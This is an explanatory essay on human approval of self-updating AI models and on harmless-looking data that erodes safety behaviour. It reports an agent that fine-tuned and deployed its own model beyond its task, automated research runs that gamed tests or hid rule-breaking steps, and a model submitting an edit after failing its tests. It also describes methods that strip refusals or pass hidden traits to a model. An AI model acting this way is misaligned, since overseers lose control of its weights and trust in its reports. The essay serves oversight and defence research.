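In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a fixed grading program, rather than the model proposing the change, accepts or rejects each edit, using problems that the model can't read. Between attempts, the model sees its earlier scores and the ID numbers of the hidden problems it fixed or broke, but not their text. A rule like this would have stopped the 9-billion-weight model that submitted an edit after failing its own tests. The system stores every accepted edit as a program and a compact set of weight changes, so a person can audit or reverse it later.

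Human approval of earlier steps doesn't guarantee that anyone approves the update. *continualcode* is a coding agent whose user accepts or denies each action before it happens. If the user denies an attempt to overwrite a test file and types a correction, the program trains the model on the correction by self-distillation in about two seconds, and the agent tries again. A company using such a tool could truthfully report that a person approves every action, even though the user has judged only the file operation and nobody reviews the resulting change to the weights before it takes effect.

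Designs also differ in what happens if nobody responds. The system in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* applies a change at once and evaluates it using scores from later sessions. Administrators can revert a new tool within a set period. If nobody reviews the tool, it can stay in use, whereas an approval step would keep the old version in use until someone reviewed the new one.

| Design | Who accepts the change | Evidence used | What people do |
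|---|---|---|---|
| Atreja's ALAS | A formula | Accuracy on held-out questions and guarded topics | Check 5 percent of the grading |
| AutoTrainess, by Yu and colleagues | The agent that built the data | Its own checks of format and quality | Write the rules in advance |
| *Recursive Self-Editing* | A fixed grading program | Problems hidden from the model | Can audit or reverse an edit later |
| *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* | A scoring rule | Scores from later sessions | Can revert new tools for a limited time |
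| *continualcode* | Nobody; a correction triggers it | None | Accept or deny each action |

If the support company appoints a reviewer, who it picks affects what the review can catch. A support manager would notice a wrong refund limit and an engineer would notice an odd learning rate, but either might miss a change in what the assistant refuses. A manager whose bonus depends on reopened tickets also has a reason to approve, with little scrutiny, any update that reduces them.

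### Proving that the approved data is the data used

A file can change between approval and training, by accident or otherwise. The usual protection is a hash, a string computed from a file's contents that comes out differently if even one character changes. At the moment of approval, the reviewer's software could store

$$h = H(D \,\|\, U \,\|\, \theta_{i-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $D$ is the final set of examples, $U$ is the update directive and $\theta_{i-1}$ is the set of starting weights, all joined end to end. The training program would compute $h$ again from the files it is about to use and stop if the two values differed. The starting weights belong in the calculation because the update's effect depends on them. After training, the program would add a hash of the new checkpoint, and the company's servers would load only checkpoints with a matching approval.

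ALAS already has most of what is needed. It puts a short hash in its file names and keeps a manifest for each session, listing the models, prompts, settings and file hashes. The hashes let it resume an interrupted run without repeating finished work, but catching a deliberate substitution is harder. The hash in Atreja's sample file name has four characters, which allow 65,536 values, so a program could try small variations of an altered file until one matched. A full-length hash makes that impractical.

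The record should also include reasons. After each iteration, the AutoTrainess agent logs its motivation, sources, starting checkpoint, data, settings, results and next step. When Yu and colleagues removed the logging and planning tools, the score fell from 32.6 to 24.1, and the number of improvements the agent kept fell from seven to two. Developers therefore have their own motive for keeping such a log, and a reviewer could use it with little extra work.

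If the agent writes the record that the reviewer reads, it may leave out its own cheating. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes a study in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ideas and settled on a training method with about 2,400 examples. People chose the problems and judged the results. Anthropic monitored 1,601 automated research runs in all and found cheating in 39, or about 2.4 percent, including attempts to game the tests or hide steps that broke the rules. At that rate, a reviewer who received one update a day would see a run with some cheating about every six weeks. The software that starts the training should therefore write the record and store it where the agent can't alter it.

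### An agent that replaced its own model

An approval step offers no protection if an agent can change the weights by another route. The clearest example so far is an experiment that Irregular, an AI lab that studies agent behavior, published in September 2026.

Irregular built a system that ran two instances of an open model, both loaded from the same checkpoint. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran the application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into commands in "kelp", a query language Irregular had made up, and initially scored zero on a set of test queries.

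According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen series. The prompt stated that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries and continued, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." This meant the agent could run commands directly on the machine. The prompt didn't mention training or deployment, but the agent could reach the application's code, the training software, the model's weights and the process for putting a new model live.

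The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the wrong answers, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which then ran both the application and every later instance of the coding agent.

When Irregular varied the conditions, agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely if there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even without any hint of training in the task or the files, although they completed the full update less reliably.

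Irregular ran two further tests of what such an update can do. In the first, it planted six made-up values in the fine-tuning data. TechRadar reports that the updated model, without access to the original data, could reproduce three of them: an API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. In the second, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The model wouldn't supply answers about those names, so the agent wrote a short program to generate the training records. Fine-tuning on them removed the refusals, and the change reached every service that used the model.

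A human reviewer could have caught both problems by reading the data. A scan for keys and addresses would probably have flagged the planted values, and anyone who knew the rule about competitors would have questioned a file full of their names. No one saw the data because the agent did not need approval.

Irregular argues for authorizing model changes separately from other maintenance. Training and deploying a model can each be legitimate engineering, but an agent that does both can make a lasting change that nobody specifically authorized. Controls should therefore cover whether a task permits changing the model at all. They should also cover how people evaluate and approve the resulting model, since the full effects of training are hard to determine. For the support company, permission to fix the application shouldn't include permission to write to the folder the servers load the model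 from.

The agent was arguably just doing its job. The model lacked information about kelp, the agent had full access, and fine-tuning was a reasonable repair. I think this strengthens the case for separate authorization, because that case doesn't depend on the agent meaning any harm.

The experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen in practice, since few companies would give one agent access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path.

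### Who has proposed human approval, and why

Fan and colleagues ask developers to evaluate every self-modified model "for safety as well as for the task", and ask that a person confirm it before use. They worry about larger models. In the model family they tested, the smallest model made no edit, the two middle sizes broke themselves, and only the largest improved itself. They expect stronger models to be better at improving themselves, and an improved model could then modify itself again. They didn't test this safeguard in their own sessions, and their main results concern math and image problems.

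*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a formal argument. A system that can modify itself can also rewrite any safeguard within its reach, so the safeguard has to be somewhere the system can't write to. The paper proposes a human veto over each self-modification loop and periodic outside audits, with the approval machinery kept physically and administratively separate from the system. Developers, operators and oversight bodies would each have responsibilities they couldn't delegate.

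The first half of that argument is convincing. In the kelp experiment, for example, the agent could write to the place where the live model was stored. But the argument doesn't show that the outside check has to be a person, because a grading program on a separate machine, with problems the model can't read, is also out of the model's reach. The better reason to involve a person is that someone has to decide which changes are wanted.

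Atreja more modestly suggests that people could replace or assist the language-model grader where the stakes are high. Other developers are moving toward less human involvement. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve another model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds, and M2.7 decided after each round whether to keep the changes. MiniMax reports a 30 percent gain on its internal tests. Its researchers step in only for critical decisions, and the company expects data construction, training and evaluation eventually to run "without human involvement". Requiring human approval of each round would have slowed the work considerably.

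Fan and colleagues, Atreja, and Yu and colleagues all measured how well models performed after an update, but none of them measured whether a person can tell a good proposed self-edit from a bad one, or how long the decision takes. Fan and colleagues produced an edit that helped, one that ruined the model, and a repair that would have worked better with 19 fewer changes. An experimenter could show all three to engineers without the results and record which ones they accept.

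## Harmless-looking training data that weakens safety behavior

The hardest proposal to review would be a batch of accurate, polite, on-topic examples that makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Researchers have produced updates like this since 2023, first with data people supplied and later with data models wrote for themselves.

### Math problems that undo safety training

The finding that harmless-looking training data can weaken safety behavior goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned models that developers had already trained to decline harmful requests. Deliberately harmful examples weakened the refusals, but so did ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it.

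Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 examples. Half taught it to refuse harmful requests, and half taught it to answer harmless requests that sound alarming. They then fine-tuned separate copies of this model on three everyday tasks, using the same training settings, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The rate was 66.0 percent after 5,000 grade-school math problems, 46.4 percent after 10,000 Python programming examples, and 6.2 percent after 5,000 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

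A reviewer would find nothing objectionable in the math problems or the reviews, and would have no reason to expect the math problems to do ten times as much damage. Angry movie reviews probably look riskier. The 66 percent figure doesn't predict results for other models, since a commercial developer's safety training is likely to be more thorough than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. But the settings and starting model were the same for both tasks, so they can't explain the gap.

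### Models that write their own exercises

In self-training, no person chooses the individual examples, so there is no natural point for someone to consider safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how this kind of training affects refusals. Most of their evidence comes from four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, which they compared before and after training with Absolute Zero, a self-play method built on coding tasks. They also tested a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights that had trained on planning tasks in model-generated settings, and SEAgent, a computer-operating agent whose practice tasks adapt to its recent failures.

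The tests ranged from 160 requests for malicious code to a collection of about 21,000 harmful questions. Every self-play model was less safe after training, and so was the Llama model on 2,000 test cases for agents. SEAgent became less safe in most risk categories on a set of 140 computer tasks. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links before self-training, but afterwards it followed the instructions and no longer treated the links as dangerous.

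All of these models also became more capable. The 7-billion-weight coding model's score on a standard math test rose from 54.0 to 72.6 percent, and SEAgent's success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0 to 40.5 percent. A company that judged the updates by usefulness alone would have approved them.

Shao and colleagues ran self-play on two of the 7-billion-weight models for 200 training steps and tested them on 400 harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout, so a reviewer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one could easily have missed the decline.

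Shao and colleagues then looked for the cause. They read the problems and solutions from one self-play run and found only coding tasks, with no explicitly unsafe content. They also used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original model on every correctly solved problem from the run. That model gave safe answers to 52.25 percent of harmful requests, compared with 63.5 percent for the model trained by self-play. They conclude that bad data is an unlikely cause and that the pressure to do well on the task may be a main one.

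The first half of that conclusion is well supported if "bad" means visibly harmful, which is also what a human reviewer would look for. The second half is less well supported because both runs trained on the model's own coding tasks, so comparing them can't separate the pressure to succeed from some property of the tasks that no reader would notice. The comparison does show that the loss isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

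Two of the four self-play models started from base versions, which hadn't been trained as assistants and so had less safety behavior to lose. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started from finished assistants in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1 and 4 billion weights. Each went through 500 steps of self-training with either Absolute Zero or a method that uses self-generated math problems. With the math method, the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 99.0 to 69.9 percent for Qwen, from 98.7 to 75.4 for Gemma and from 96.2 to 72.1 for Llama. Absolute Zero had a similar effect.

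The models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and the decline then leveled off. But when Liu, Fu and Ho continued training Gemma for 5,000 steps, the rate fell further, to 61.2 percent. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied learning within a model's rounding range.

Safety can also fail suddenly. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues gave a simulated customer-service agent a growing memory of past conversations and ratings. Its behavior on test queries was stable for about fifty rounds. Then it granted a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The experiment used only ten test queries and changed the agent's memory, not its weights. But the support assistant writes its training examples from conversations like the refund one,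 and a reviewer would see a satisfied customer and a polite reply.

### A model that trains on its own refusals

In the experiments described so far, the training data had nothing to do with refusing. Adding examples of good refusals to such data may not protect the model. In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang started with a model's own refusals, praised them, and ended up with a model that answered almost any harmful request.

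The experiments used self-distillation in which only the teacher was given a short remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the models, Qwen3 and Phi-4 with 14 billion weights each, initially declined or answered safely. In one version, the teacher saw the remark and wrote the answer, and the student learned to produce that answer without the remark. In the other, the student wrote the answer and the teacher only supplied corrected probabilities. The method is called recursive because the weights changed after every answer and the changed model became the teacher for the next one.

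Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that didn't include the training prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests the models complied with when the teacher wrote the answers.

| Training | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 26 |
| 20 harmful requests, with "Excellent" | 97 | 94 |
| 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests, with "Excellent" | 72 | 90 |
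| Selected harmless requests only, with "Excellent" | 83 | 70 |
| 20 harmful requests, with a friendly simulated user | up to 64 | not tested |

When the student wrote the answers, the effect was smaller but still large. With "Excellent", compliance reached 47 to 57 percent, and with "I like Owls" it reached 73 percent for Qwen3.

The simulated user is the closest to real use. Another model played an enthusiastic or practical customer who was told to accept refusals and never push for more. After early refusals it wrote things like "I appreciate the clear and firm response". It was also told to be positive about whatever it read, so once the model began to comply, the user praised that too. Real customers are less consistent, but a support assistant that learns from customer feedback will still collect plenty of thanks for polite refusals, and no reviewer would think to remove them.

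Several controls narrow down the cause. Before training, adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompt didn't make the models more compliant, and adding "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same. Compliance fell slightly when Abdel Sadek and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the first set of safe answers, and it didn't rise when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout. The damage therefore depended on the teacher changing along with the student.

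A reviewer who approved the first batch of 20 refusals would have been right that they were safe, but the model wrote new answers to train on after each change to its weights. In the runs on harmful requests, a reviewer who read every round would have seen the model start complying instead of refusing and could have stopped the training. Reading every round might not have helped in the runs on harmless requests, because every example was an answer to an innocent question.

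Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected those harmless requests with a method that scores examples by their gradients, because harmless requests chosen at random hadn't caused the problem in preliminary runs. This is reassuring for a company whose data is an ordinary mix, but the researchers report no figures for those runs, and one of their later results points the other way. Twenty harmless requests that the same method ranked as the least risky still raised Phi-4's compliance from 26 percent to 55 percent.

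The models already complied with 26 to 31 percent of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench before training, so training explains only part of the headline numbers. For each condition, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the model from whichever pass through the data scored highest for harmful behavior on held-out questions, excluding models whose text had become gibberish. The 97 percent is therefore a peak, and a company that stopped training at another point might see a much lower figure. With longer training, the models eventually broke down, for example by repeating the remark.

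A second test, StrongREJECT, grades how harmful each answer is instead of only counting refusals. Training on the selected harmless requests raised Qwen3's score on this test from about 11 to 24 percent, a far smaller rise than the one from 31 to 83 in the table. Apparently, many of the new answers complied with the request but weren't very useful to someone with bad intentions.

However, when the teacher wrote the answers, Qwen3 reached its peak of 97 percent after only six passes through 20 prompts, or 120 small changes to the weights. If the support assistant's method rewrote the answers during training, a single approved update of 2,000 examples could involve more steps than this whole experiment.

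Checks of general ability wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the models did as well as before on grade-school math and on following instructions. The problem was worse in larger models. Among six Qwen3 models, the smallest became less compliant after training, while the largest, with 32 billion weights, became 64 points more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only two model families and no larger models, so the trend may not continue in the much larger ones that leading companies sell.

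### Why harmless data has this effect

Researchers have three main explanations, and more than one of them could be true.

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mainly changes how a model begins its answer. A refusal usually opens with words like "I'm sorry, but I can't", and the rest follows from that opening. If the model begins differently, little in its later behavior steers it back to refusing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the original and retrained models token by token and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens, which supports this explanation.

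They suggest that the remark shifts those first probabilities a little and that the recursion amplifies the shift. Some made-up numbers show how that could work. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99 percent of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1, and suppose the remark multiplies the odds by $k = 0.9$. If each round starts from the result of the last, the odds after $n$ rounds are

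$$o_n = k^n\, o_0.$$

The refusal rate is 98.9 percent after one round, 97.2 percent after ten, and about 49 percent after 44. With a fixed teacher, the student would approach 98.9 percent and stay there, which matches the control in which the teacher didn't change. The arithmetic doesn't fully account for the results, because in the original models the remarks left compliance unchanged or lowered it. A shift of a tenth of a point would be too small to measure, but if a remark made refusals more likely at first, its effect must have reversed during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis.

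The second explanation is forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treat refusing as the first task a model learned and the new data as a second task that overwrites it. On this account, a model trained only on thousands of math examples gets no practice at refusing and loses that behavior, just as the models in earlier sections lost old facts when they learned new ones. This explanation fits the math and coding experiments well, but it fits the experiment with praised refusals less easily, because there the model lost its safety behavior while it was practicing refusals.

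The third explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, and training moves the weights against it to reduce the error. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the error on the new data, $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the error on a set of refusals, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one training step on the new data, the error on the refusals is approximately

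$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The dot product $g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ measures how far the gradients for the new task and for safety agree. If it is positive, learning the new task also helps the model refuse, whereas if it is negative, every step on the new task makes refusals a little less reliable. A reader can't determine the sign from the text of a math problem alone, because it also depends on the model's current weights.

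Alssum and colleagues tested a method that bears on this explanation. It computes both gradients and, whenever the dot product is negative, subtracts the conflicting part from the new task's gradient before the weights change:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

After training on math with this correction, the attack success rate was 0.9 percent, compared with 66.0 percent without it, and the model's math score fell only from 24.8 to 22.6. Removing the conflict prevented nearly all the damage, so the conflict probably caused most of it, at least for this model and task.

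These mechanisms all work with harmless data. Emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects, differs because the harm is in the data and a careful programmer could find it.

### Settings and methods that reduce the loss

The update directive also matters because, according to the formula for one training step, the damage from a step is proportional to the learning rate. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally weakened a model's safety more. An engineer reviewing an update could therefore reduce the risk without reading any examples, by sending back any directive that sets an unusually high learning rate or small batch size.

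Gentler training settings don't remove the problem, because many small steps can add up to a large change. In the experiment with praised refusals, the runs where the student wrote the answers used smaller steps and still reached 47 to 73 percent compliance, though this took 20 to 50 passes through the prompts. Those runs differed from the others in method too, so they don't isolate the effect of step size. In Alssum and colleagues' work, identical settings led to an attack success rate of 66.0 percent after training on math and 6.2 percent after training on movie reviews.

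Alssum and colleagues got better results with methods from continual learning. The table compares some of the methods on the same Llama 2 model. The math score is the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Attack success after math (%) | Math score | Attack success after coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 |
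| Dark experience replay | Rehearses stored refusals, matching the safe model's raw scores for each token | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each step that conflicts with stored refusals | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps the model's internal state close to the safe model's | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 |
| Model merging | Combines the weights from both stages after training | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 |
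| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalizes changes to weights that matter for refusals | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 |

For the math task, rehearsal needed only 250 stored safety examples, 5 percent of the size of the new dataset. It lowered math performance by 2.8 points and probably made the model somewhat less helpful. In a harder version of the experiment, where a tenth of the new data was deliberately harmful, the model trained with rehearsal refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A support assistant trained this way might turn away customers who ask how to kill a frozen app.

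For the support company, 5 percent would mean adding 100 refusals to each day's 2,000 examples. If the company used the same 100 each time, software could confirm that every batch contained them. But Alssum and colleagues tested a single round of fine-tuning on data that users supplied. Nobody in these studies ran such a method through ninety self-updates in a row, where small losses could build up.

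Liu, Fu and Ho tried a different kind of protection on self-training itself. They used transcoders, add-on networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of separate features. With 1,429 harmful prompts they identified the features that push the model toward refusing, which came to between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the total. They then changed the objective of self-training to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}(\theta),$$

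where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ rewards success at the task, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ measures how far the refusal features have moved from their original values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement counts.

With these anchors, refusal rates stayed above 95 percent in all three model families, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without them. The more familiar approach of adding a penalty for unsafe outputs to the reward protected refusals only partly and reduced the task gains. The anchors also kept refusals high over 5,000 steps of training on the smaller Gemma model, which ended with a refusal rate of 95.8 percent, compared with 61.2 percent without them.

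Liu, Fu and Ho give the value of $\lambda$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The higher value is more likely to be right, because the refusal rate in their test on Llama reached only about 90 percent at 0.5. They report that at 0.8 the model refused fewer than 18 percent of 1,000 ordinary requests, which is a poor result if the true figure is close to 18 percent.

Liu, Fu and Ho's mathematical guarantee also assumes that refusing depends mainly on the anchored features. Under that assumption, if the anchor term stays below $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. When they switched those features off in Llama, the refusal rate fell from 96.2 to 48.7 percent, while switching off random features had no consistent effect. About half of the refusals survived, so refusing also depends on something else in the model that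 the anchors don't protect.

Repairing a model's safety after training seems harder than protecting it during training. Shao and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through self-play, using 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-play.

Shao and colleagues also offer a checklist for deploying self-modifying systems. They recommend an automatic safety test of every modified component before it goes live, and human review of any attempt to change the system's fundamental goals or safety constraints. The human review rule would do little against the updates described here. The batch of math problems that left Llama 2 answering two thirds of harmful requests contained no attempt to change a goal or safety constraint, so it would not have triggered human review.

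## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

Harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals, and it can also give a model a particular trait that appears nowhere in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on lists of numbers, and it began to name owls as its favorite animal because the model that wrote the lists preferred owls. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

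### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues used two copies of one model. They gave the first copy, the teacher, a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation). One prompt began, "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a program discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt, then asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

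According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favorite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers wasn't enough by itself to produce the effect.

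Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about math problems. One teacher in the math experiment was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked well-intentioned. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Lists of numbers also passed on misalignment, even after a filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A careful human reviewing the worked solutions would have applied much the same standard as the math filter and approved the same data.

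Cloud and colleagues then tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify the examples and by putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither method worked reliably. They also read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

Another approach is to estimate, from gradients, how much each example pushed the student toward the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three small open models. On a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and a preference for dogs, training on the tenth of the tokens that the best method ranked highest had the same effect as training on all of them. That method did worse when the preference was for elephants, and on another model it could barely identify which whole examples mattered. All three methods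 need test questions about the trait, so a reviewer would have to know in advance which trait to look for.

Weckbecker and colleagues cite reports of similar transfer through faithful paraphrases and through preference labels, where the teacher only marks which of two answers is better. Each of those choices might look reasonable to a reviewer.

A preference for owls is easy to produce with a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the original study, tested more complicated behavior in newer Qwen models. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent in the best setup. In a setup with weaker transfer, students trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions didn't improve.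 Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

A third teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5 percent of such questions and never for questions with men's names. A reviewer would have to suspect such a rule to test for it.

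The students in the chess experiment and the main French experiment trained on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, they needed 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many, to pass on the French rule. The student followed it 17.0 percent of the time at best and 8.5 percent at the end. Self-distillation also trains on probabilities, so it may be more exposed to such transfer than fine-tuning on written examples.

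### Why the starting weights matter

The traits mostly fail to pass between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. The pattern in the data therefore seems to affect mainly models whose weights are the same as the teacher's or closely matched to them.

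Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since changed slightly, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For any input $x$, their outputs now differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by approximately

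$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This is a simplified version of the argument. The dot product $\delta\cdot\Delta$ measures whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, and it can't be negative, whatever $x$ is. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights, and so toward the teacher's other behavior. The argument would fail if the two models started from different weights, because the student's table would not describe how the teacher had changed.

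The theorem gives only the direction of one small step. It doesn't establish that any particular trait will appear, or how strong a trait becomes after thousands of steps. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a much simpler network, where a student learned to recognize handwritten digits without training on any digit images or on the teacher's scores for digits.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt, since the two have identical weights and $\Delta$ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for this case. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and they found that a system prompt changes these by roughly the same amount whatever the question. That average change is

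$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are prompts with and without the trait, and $x$ is a question. Researchers call a fixed change like this a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activations steers the model's behavior. Training on the teacher's number lists makes the student produce a similar change with no prompt at all.

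Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote, with the trait prompt still in place. Students of that teacher acquired almost none of the trait. When the researchers instead reversed the matching change in a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared. The explanation also predicts which traits will pass. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that didn't change the original model's stated preference, and a preference for those four never passed to a student.

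A steering vector doesn't fully account for the student's performance. The best one Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached 48.8 percent, compared with the student's 59.8 percent. It also failed completely on larger counts, some of which the student got right.

Shared weights may not be necessary either. *Nature*'s version of the paper extends the condition to "behaviourally matched" models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. These exceptions matter for companies that train on another developer's output. A self-update meets even the strictest version of the condition, because the same model writes the data and learns from it.

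### The dispute over LoRA

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on a quirk of the training method. In their experiments, it appeared when they trained a LoRA adapter but not when they trained all the weights.

An adapter's capacity depends on its rank. If $W_0$ is one of the model's original tables of weights, LoRA adds to it a product of two thin tables,

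$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at a range of ranks. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favorite animal.

| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
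|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 2.1 |

For each animal, the effect rises with rank and then falls. Nief and colleagues suggest that a model could match the teacher's numbers by learning only which digits are common, but that at some ranks it learns a solution in which the digits and the preference are entangled.

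The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with Qwen's standard system prompt, which introduces the model by name. At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under that prompt, 12.9 percent with no system prompt, and 19.9 percent under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it off only for that word removed the effect. A Llama model showed almost no transfer in any setup.

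Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights of three open models. The two groups disagree about the role of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues saw the effect only with optimizers that scale the change separately for each weight, while Nief and colleagues got similar results with the simplest optimizer, which uses one scale for all weights.

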